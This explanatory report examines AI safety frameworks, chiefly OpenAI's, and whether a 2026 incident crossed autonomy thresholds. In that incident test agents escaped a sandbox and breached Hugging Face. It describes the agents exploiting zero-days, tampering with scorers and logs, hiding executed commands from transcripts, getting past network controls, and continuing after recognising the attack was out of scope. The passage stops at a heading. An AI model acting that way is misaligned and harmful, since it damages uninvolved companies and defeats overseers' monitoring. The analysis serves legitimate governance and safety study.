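# AI developers' safety thresholds for autonomous behaviour, and whether an unintended breach by an agent crosses them

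## What a safety framework is and what its thresholds measure

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and commits to protections once a model has them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They all address catastrophic harms from the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models. Other policies cover everyday faults such as wrong answers or offensive text.

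The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a 2024 submission to the US standards agency NIST, traces safety frameworks to September 2023, when Anthropic released the first one with help from the testing organisation ARC Evals (now METR). ARC Evals set out the basic structure in a blog post a few days later, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework in December. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

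Safety frameworks use if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. X is a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, if a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. Developers cannot reliably predict which abilities their next model will have, but if-then commitments let them decide in advance how they will respond to an ability that may or may not appear.

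### Agents, sandboxes and capability evaluations

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The user sets a goal and the agent chooses most of the steps, running a command and reading the result before it picks the next one. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes consumer agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. Because an agent acts directly, it can mistakenly delete a file or log in to another machine before a person sees the error, whereas a chatbot's error has no effect until a person acts on it.

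For this reason, developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the sandbox as separate from both its internal infrastructure and the public internet. This isolation depends on software and network settings, which can have flaws.

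A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. OpenAI runs these tests at the model's highest settings, with the best supporting software available, and on a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. It does this to approximate what a determined attacker, who would look for ways around the refusals, could get out of the model. The July incident arose from tests in which OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards for the same reason.

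The Preparedness Framework uses two kinds of tests, "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI sets in advance the score that would indicate a crossed threshold. Deep dives are slower and more expensive. In these, outside experts attack the system, or a laboratory study tests whether the model's advice works in practice. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, weighs the results with all other available evidence and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or prompts may later reveal more capability.

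"The model crossed the threshold" can therefore mean either that the model has the ability the threshold describes or that OpenAI has formally determined that it does. Outsiders with good evidence can argue about the ability, but only OpenAI can make the determination. The full set of safeguards depends on that determination, although OpenAI also promises to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, the company reports that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold as a precaution, because it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that they were.

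### Capability, propensity and event

A rule about something dangerous can be based on what the thing can do, what it tends to do, or what it has done. For example, a town that wants fewer dog bites could require a muzzle on every dog above 30 kilograms, because a heavy dog can injure someone badly whatever its temper. It could instead have a trainer assess each dog and require muzzles for those that snap at strangers. Or it could require a muzzle on any dog that has bitten someone.

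These rules apply to different dogs. Under the weight rule, a placid mastiff must wear a muzzle and a bad-tempered terrier need not. If the terrier bites the postman, the bite proves that it can bite through a trouser leg and suggests that it may do so again. But the terrier still weighs less than 30 kilograms, so it needs a muzzle only if the town also has a rule about bites.

In AI safety terms, the weight rule concerns a capability, the trainer's assessment a propensity, and the bite rule an event. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. For example, a system that assigns staff to tasks may be able to find the best allocation but still produce a worse one because it favours one gender or age group.

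The difference between capability and propensity also affects measurement. In the standard statistical model of test results, more capability always means a higher chance of success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that a propensity often has an ideal range, with success less likely on either side of it. On a question about a gamble, for example, a system can fail by being reckless or by being too cautious to bet at all. To measure propensity separately from capability, they wrote test questions so easy that ability would not decide the result. Across six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The study measured mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so it supports the distinction but does not show how to measure a tendency to break out of a test.

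OpenAI has tried to measure something closer to that. *Path to Astra* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Astra, on very hard hacking tasks in which testers had planted "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the honeypots in 56% of the tests. Astra did so in none, although it is considerably better at hacking. A rule based on capability would therefore prioritise Astra for safeguards over Sol, and a rule based on propensity would reverse that order.

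Those figures come from a simulated environment in which OpenAI had told the models to develop attacks, and the company notes that they do not describe normal use. A result of zero in a test also does not prove that the behaviour is gone. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. This is one reason a threshold for propensity is difficult to write.

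Most published thresholds refer to capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to AI, notes this about the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Regulators have often used a cruder proxy, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. OpenAI words its thresholds in terms of what a system "might be able to" do, or help someone do. Its framework mentions propensity only in two of the areas that the company is still studying and for which it has set no binding threshold. Published testing also focuses on capability. *Code World Model Preparedness Report (2026)*, on a model for programming, contains several tests of biological knowledge but only one assessment of propensity, which covers honesty and is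 described in the report as an initial step.

A good argument for defining thresholds by capability is that a developer can test for an ability before anyone comes to harm, whereas a rule triggered by an event may take effect only after a disaster. OpenAI makes a similar point, that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. But a developer can know exactly how capable a model is and still be wrong about what it will do, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* objects that a capability threshold by itself does not stop an AI system from going rogue.

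OpenAI keeps its rules about events elsewhere, in the safety incidents section of its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under these rules, staff assess an incident's severity, look for the root cause and work out whether the company must report it to the authorities. An incident triggers these procedures regardless of any capability test results.

### High, Critical and severe harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas that the company calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new pathways that have no precedent.

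The levels also differ in when safeguards are required. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model, and suitable security controls during development. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The reasoning is that a model this capable can do damage without being released, if someone steals it or it acts on its own. Critical is the highest level in the framework, but OpenAI can still release a model at that level. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced the general release of Astra, the first model it had placed at Critical, on the ground that its protections were now strong enough.

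By "severe harm", OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set the bar high on purpose, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

This definition describes the harm that a capability could lead to. It is not a test for incidents, and a model can cross a threshold without anyone having suffered that harm. An incident that does little damage may therefore reveal a Critical capability. A model could also take part in an expensive and plainly criminal intrusion using methods so ordinary that they reveal no capability near the threshold.

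### Voluntary commitments and legal duties

The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment, so the pressure on OpenAI to keep it comes from employees, customers and the press. The Federation of American Scientists saw two weaknesses in such commitments: their success depends on the developer's good faith, and the early frameworks relied on phrases such as a "substantial increase" in risk, which reasonable people can interpret differently. Since safeguards take money and time, a developer has an incentive to choose the interpretation that requires fewer of them. A developer can also change the text. After the July incident, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, which it would revise.

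When the law requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, the developer may still write much of the content, but departing from the text can break the law, and a public authority can act on it. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most measures of this kind were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It also kept its Preparedness Framework, which covers its own practices, including those that OpenAI (2026) describes as going beyond what the law requires.

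The two documents overlap only in part. The legal document's top tier for cyber offence repeats the wording of the Critical cybersecurity threshold almost exactly, but its threshold for harm is far lower than the other document's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Anyone who claims that a model has crossed a threshold therefore needs to say which document's threshold they mean.

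In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that no one had told them to attack it. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers regard the breach as the first real case of loss of control over an AI system, a long-feared scenario, though the immediate damage was limited. The breach was evidence of both what the models could do and what they tended to do, but the thresholds in OpenAI's framework refer almost entirely to capability. This raises the question of which rule, if any, the breach triggered.

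## Establishing the facts: how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside researchers have each published a first-hand account of the breach. Hugging Face could see what reached its servers. OpenAI holds the records of what its agents did and wrote, and the outside researchers worked from the portion OpenAI gave them. The accounts agree on the main dates, so the sequence of events is fairly certain. They differ more on the agents' motives, and only OpenAI has given an inside account of how its staff handled the early warnings.

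The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. The test's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages from an internal store that ran on Artifactory, a commercial product. The store had limited internet access to download packages, and it became the agents' main way out of the sandboxes.

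### Early signs, May to July

The behaviour began during training, two months before the breach. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it could not open. It tried to use Artifactory as a relay to the internet, which failed but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for a different task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. They did not need to hack anything to do this, because OpenAI had given all the agents the same login.

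On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the message board. The same day, agents in unrelated research found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July breach. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

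On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw that gave them administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning on the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call responders advised there was no need to stop the run.

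The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July, they overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that no one had authorised and other signs that the agents had taken over the whole store. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Rebuilding the store also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

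### The break-in and its discovery

Within a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet. On 8 July they set up a new message board, this time by writing messages in the names of folders. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible and was asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting.

On 9 July agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers return confidential data, including credentials for the company's internal systems. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI calculates that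 they gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours later.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. The outside researchers suspect that some external process ended the agents' runs, but do not know which. The attack had therefore slowed before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

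Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face's staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

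By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The attack set off a security alert, which was OpenAI's first sign that anything was wrong, eight days after the first theft of Hugging Face's data. The alert led staff to the ExploitGym runs, which they began to shut down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

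### What the outside investigation could check

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the main independent evidence. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the team valued at about $400,000.

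OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

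The team tested whether the data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for their authors. They traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced each message, and nearly all the others to a likely author. The check mattered because an earlier, smaller set of transcripts from OpenAI covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

The transcripts often ran to millions of words, too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, do most of the reading and classifying. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The count of 700 attackers is therefore a good estimate but not an exact figure, and descriptions of what a particular agent meant call for more caution.

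OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's network, the quality of the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the team says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is strong evidence of what the agents did and wrote during one week. The evidence of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, is still OpenAI's own account.

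### Why the agents did it

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the answers to the test. That is roughly right, but the agents already had many of the answers. Within hours of starting the new board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. Some had also read the research paper that describes the test, and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained a flag and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw.

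The agents then spent much of their effort making a stolen answer look legitimate. They tried to swap the target software for an easier version, tamper with the scorer and falsify the records of their own actions. Hugging Face was attractive because it might hold records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Sol classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap.

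The effort was unnecessary because the scorer OpenAI used did not check how an agent had found its flag. An agent could have passed by submitting a stolen one.

The agents' assigned tasks largely explain why they started looking for a way to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find and use the board. Agents had no option to give up, so one with a large reasoning budget and an impossible task had a lot of time to try other approaches.

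Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. An internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1 carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. When OpenAI reviewed IM1's training, it found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, and the training process rewarded the result. OODA Loop's *What Happened* focuses its criticism on this, arguing that the models built a board for sharing ways to cheat while still in training and that OpenAI went on to train them on that basis. OpenAI's own account supports this, stating that the agents that set up the new board on 8 July had been in training while the old board and its route to the internet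 were open.

OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. In a test it built afterwards, attacks on systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their previous rate when the models ran with the instructions and software of its coding product, Codex. This preliminary result suggests that the tendency to attack such systems depends heavily on how a developer sets up a model. The tendency was still real in the setting where OpenAI had left those protections out.

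#### What the agents recognised

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, according to chains of thought that OpenAI released to the investigators. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned that the task was impossible, that its peers were already doing it and that it should continue. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this kind of recognition, but they found it often, and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. This evidence contradicts earlier reports, which suggested that the agents had not understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's own analysis, wrote in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who saw a cautious agent mapping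 out what it could do.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and declined to do either, but carried on with the rest of the attack. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. These were exceptions. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for some hours, and more than 90% of them joined.

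No agent alerted a person, though Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it. Some treated it as outside their task, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote that there was no user to notify. Agents often looked for permission on the board instead. In an example from OpenAI, one agent paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others.

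### Why OpenAI did not stop it sooner

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the central criticism that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The failure to act on the 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse, because responders had by then found the message board and seen agents using Artifactory to move into the network. Both were central to the breach two weeks later. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know that the board existed or what the communication between agents meant. One team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders treated the outage as a break-in through a software flaw. They fixed the flaw and restarted the same kind of agents on the same kind of system.

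OpenAI says that misbehaviour by agents did not fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it required knowledge spread across several teams. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report it does not explain why the team that saw the board in May did not raise a wider alarm.

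OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work and was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first theft of data from Hugging Face, and the agents reasoned explicitly about cheating. They learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 transcripts contain small tests of this trick, but the investigators found no attempt to disguise the reasoning itself.

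There are two reasons to treat the claim with caution. First, OpenAI used what it had learned from this incident to improve its monitoring methods for the investigation, so catching the same incident is an easy test. Second, paging someone does not itself stop an agent. On 27 June, staff received an alert, found the right evidence and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause such activity unless they can quickly rule out a problem.

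Some security engineers see the breach mainly as a failure of isolation. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by someone who works on Linux and containers, argues that containers, the software partitions that separate programs on a shared machine, are not reliable barriers because the operating system beneath them has flaws. On this view, the mistake was to let thousands of agents that were good at finding flaws share one internet-connected service. OpenAI's repairs suggest that it largely agrees. It removed Artifactory from the research environment, now requires stronger sandboxes for risky work, and controls their network access with two independent layers.

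Weak isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to, or why so many continued after recognising that the target was off limits. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The weaker the sandbox, the less an escape from it proves about the models' abilities. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of those abilities, because the agents had to get through the defences of a company that had no part in the test.

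### The facts that a threshold claim depends on

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* noted that, within days, AI safety experts were saying the breach showed OpenAI's models had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. That claim, and any claim about autonomy, depends on a few details of the breach.

The new message board was in use for about five days before Hugging Face cut the agents off, and agents had access to Hugging Face's internal systems for about two of those days. Many individual agents ran for several days, but the campaign did not depend on any one of them, because agents that were running out of budget passed their notes to others. For example, the agent that started the main board gave its research to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. The record therefore shows more clearly how long a group of agents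 could pursue a goal than how long one agent could alone.

**Human direction.** No person chose Hugging Face as a target or guided the attack. But people had asked the agents to hack the software in their assigned tasks, switched off the usual safeguards and given some agents very large budgets. They had also instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail the task if it used any other method.

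The agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's own network and an application hosted on Modal, though Modal says its platform itself remained secure. According to OpenAI, the agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other public services. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish.

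**Novelty.** The agents found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers), some in Artifactory and two in the way Hugging Face processed datasets. They combined these with more ordinary methods, such as using passwords and tokens that people had left online. In the later attack on OpenAI's network, they also adapted a published exploit for a known Linux flaw. The attack was partly novel, and its success depended on both kinds of method.

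**Effects.** OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, placing some of it in public repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached the live product. OpenAI lists no injuries and gives no estimate of the cost. It says the breach did not affect its own customers' data.

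**Models.** IM1 accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. IM1 agents found the Hugging Face logins, devised the main exploits and carried out the main break-in. One Sol agent repeated an IM1 exploit on a different Hugging Face worker, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked its attempts to go further. Other Sol agents read or copied small amounts of private data, in one case using a credential from the board. A third model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, appeared only in the attack on OpenAI's network on 19 July. It regained administrator access to Artifactory using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

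The evidence of dangerous ability is much stronger for IM1, which OpenAI never meant to release, than for Sol, which was already available to the public. But the evidence for IM1 comes from hundreds of copies working together. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

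## Finding the clauses on autonomy in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's first safety framework had a risk category for autonomy, with its own levels and limits. The version in force during the breach has no such category. It keeps binding thresholds for one part of the old category, AI that speeds up AI research, and places the rest among areas still under study. The company's legal framework adds another set of definitions under the heading "loss of control". Whether the breach crossed an autonomy threshold depends on which of these texts is applied.

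### Model Autonomy in the 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each had four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI reasoned that an autonomous model could help people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts when others try to shut it down. A model would also need autonomy before it could copy itself out of the company's control, improve itself or acquire resources.

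At Medium, a model could carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server. At High, it could "execute open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" (ML is machine learning), and the work had to be a significant step towards self-improvement. Any one of three abilities was enough for Critical:

- to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction;
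- to "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", which means copying itself out past existing defences;
- to do AI research with full autonomy.

OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could not release a model that still scored High with safeguards, or further develop one that still scored Critical. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative and expected to refine them. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for autonomy "seems too high", and that the framework relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit.

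The July breach would probably not have met the 2023 wording for High or Critical. High concerned machine-learning work, and the agents were hacking. Escaping from a sandbox is also different from self-exfiltration, because the sandbox only carries out the commands a model chooses, while the model itself runs elsewhere. To exfiltrate itself, a model would have to copy its weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. OpenAI's 16-entry timeline of the incident does not record an agent doing this. The closest event it records is on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The company quarantined IM1's weights afterwards.

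The agents did not survive "in the wild" either. They had footholds on other companies' machines, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers to run the model.

### How OpenAI divided the category in 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its Model Autonomy category with three narrower ones. AI Self-improvement, a Tracked Category with High and Critical thresholds, covers AI research. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers survival and replication, and Long-range Autonomy covers the ability to carry out long plans without direction. Both of these are Research Categories. None of the new category definitions mentions self-exfiltration by name.

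A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI defines roughly as follows:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm in the area.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how the harm would come about, ends in severe harm.
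- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI argued that self-improvement qualified because AI capabilities might accelerate quickly and be hard to track, with consequences that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to reverse. It judged that the threat models for the other two areas were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the same scrutiny, though those areas might qualify later. It noted that the tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other two.

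OpenAI does not state which of the five criteria Long-range Autonomy failed. It describes Research Categories in general as areas that either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or cause no direct harm but weaken the safeguards against other risks. Long-range Autonomy seems to fit both descriptions. The ability to carry out a long plan is harmless when used to tidy a spreadsheet, and becomes dangerous only in combination with another ability, such as hacking.

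The breach strengthens the case for promoting Long-range Autonomy to a Tracked Category, though not on every criterion. There is now a documented path from an impossible test question to an attack on another company, so the risk's plausibility is hard to dispute. The risk also looks net new. Skilled people could have broken into a company with the tools of 2021, but the criterion depends partly on who the attacker is, and no person directed this attack.

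Measurement remains difficult because the agents' behaviour changed so much with their instructions and software. Hugging Face shut the agents out and replaced stolen credentials within days, so this harm was neither immediate on a large scale nor beyond remedy. A future campaign might be both, but making that case requires a threat model, the part OpenAI called immature.

### What the Research Categories commit OpenAI to

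For every Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes. The framework also lists a response for each category in a column headed "Potential response". The corresponding column for Tracked Categories contains safeguard guidelines, most of which begin with "require" or "halt".

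#### Long-range Autonomy

OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack. This includes successful social engineering (manipulating people) "when needed". If a model with this ability is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI may require a safeguards report on misalignment. It would decide on further consequences, such as conditions for internal use, "as this category matures".

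The definition sets no minimum duration. The test is whether the actions could add up to a harm at the High level, and whether "a model" had the ability or only a large group of agents did. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* (2026) described the standard as the ability to work independently over extended periods, and suggested that models that ran for days would seem to meet it. That is a reasonable first impression, but running for days does not by itself meet the definition. Whether a model meets it matters in practice because OpenAI has treated this ability as a condition for some of its cybersecurity safeguards.

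#### Autonomous Replication and Adaptation

This category describes a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. It applies whether someone instructs the model or it acts on its own initiative. The potential response is to convert the category into a Tracked Category, which means OpenAI would respond to such a model by starting to write thresholds for it. The entry lists no safeguard that would apply in the meantime.

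The definition also requires the model to do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", which matters for the breach. Agents that spread by hacking use a cybersecurity capability, so their conduct falls outside this category even if they meet every other condition. OpenAI presumably wanted to avoid counting one risk twice. But hacking is an obvious way for a model to acquire computers it has no right to use, and the exclusion leaves that case to the cybersecurity thresholds.

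#### Undermining Safeguards

The breach best fits this category, which covers both the ability and the propensity to undermine a model's safeguards, for example through deception or collusion with the models that oversee it. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet on 9 July. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then found a way around them. Other agents tried to falsify the records of their actions. An OpenAI review could easily find both ability and propensity here.

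Under this entry, if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI's argument that its safeguards are adequate must hold up against the behaviour the company has discovered. For instance, OpenAI could not rely on a type of sandbox that the model had already escaped. The entry does not call for a pause or a report to anyone outside the company.

#### Sandbagging

The framework's definition of sandbagging covers the ability and propensity to respond to tests in a way that "significantly diverges from performance under real conditions". Read literally, this includes an agent that inflates its score with stolen answers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the 2025 version, describes sandbagging more narrowly, as intentional underperformance, and the framework's potential responses fit that narrower meaning. OpenAI would find a way of testing that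 overcomes the problem, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. An upper bound protects against a model that hides its ability, but it does not correct a score that is too high. The agents in July were trying hard to pass, so the breach provides little evidence about sandbagging in the usual sense.

### Objections to the 2025 text

Critics at the time thought the new framework left too much unspecified. In ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman credited OpenAI with fixing a "deeply confused" approach to misuse. But he wanted a commitment to report incidents and a statement of which threats and attackers OpenAI did and did not plan to withstand. He listed the Research Categories among the less central changes. That was a fair description of their legal weight, but one of them contained most of the framework's material relevant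 to a breach like the one in July.

The text supports the complaint about vagueness. OpenAI does not define how long a "long-horizon" sequence is, how many successful attempts would show an ability, or how many copies of a model may work together before the result no longer counts as that model's own. It also sets no date by which a Research Category must mature. Two people outside OpenAI who read the same transcripts could reasonably disagree on whether IM1 had Long-range Autonomy.

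OpenAI's defence is that binding thresholds need tests. The company wanted Tracked Categories to cover abilities it could measure at each major release, and a threshold without a reliable test could lead to false alarms or false reassurance. This is a strong reason not to invent a numerical limit for autonomy, but a weaker reason to have no rules in the meantime. A developer can commit to pausing a run when agents attack another company, and that commitment doesn't require measuring their autonomy.

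The change also affected abilities that had never been part of Model Autonomy. In 2023 OpenAI tested for deception and social engineering under persuasion, a category with its own binding levels. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. Deception now appears under Undermining Safeguards and social engineering under Long-range Autonomy, neither of which has a threshold. In thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the argument for dropping persuasion unconvincing. He reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a Research Category.

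### The self-improvement thresholds

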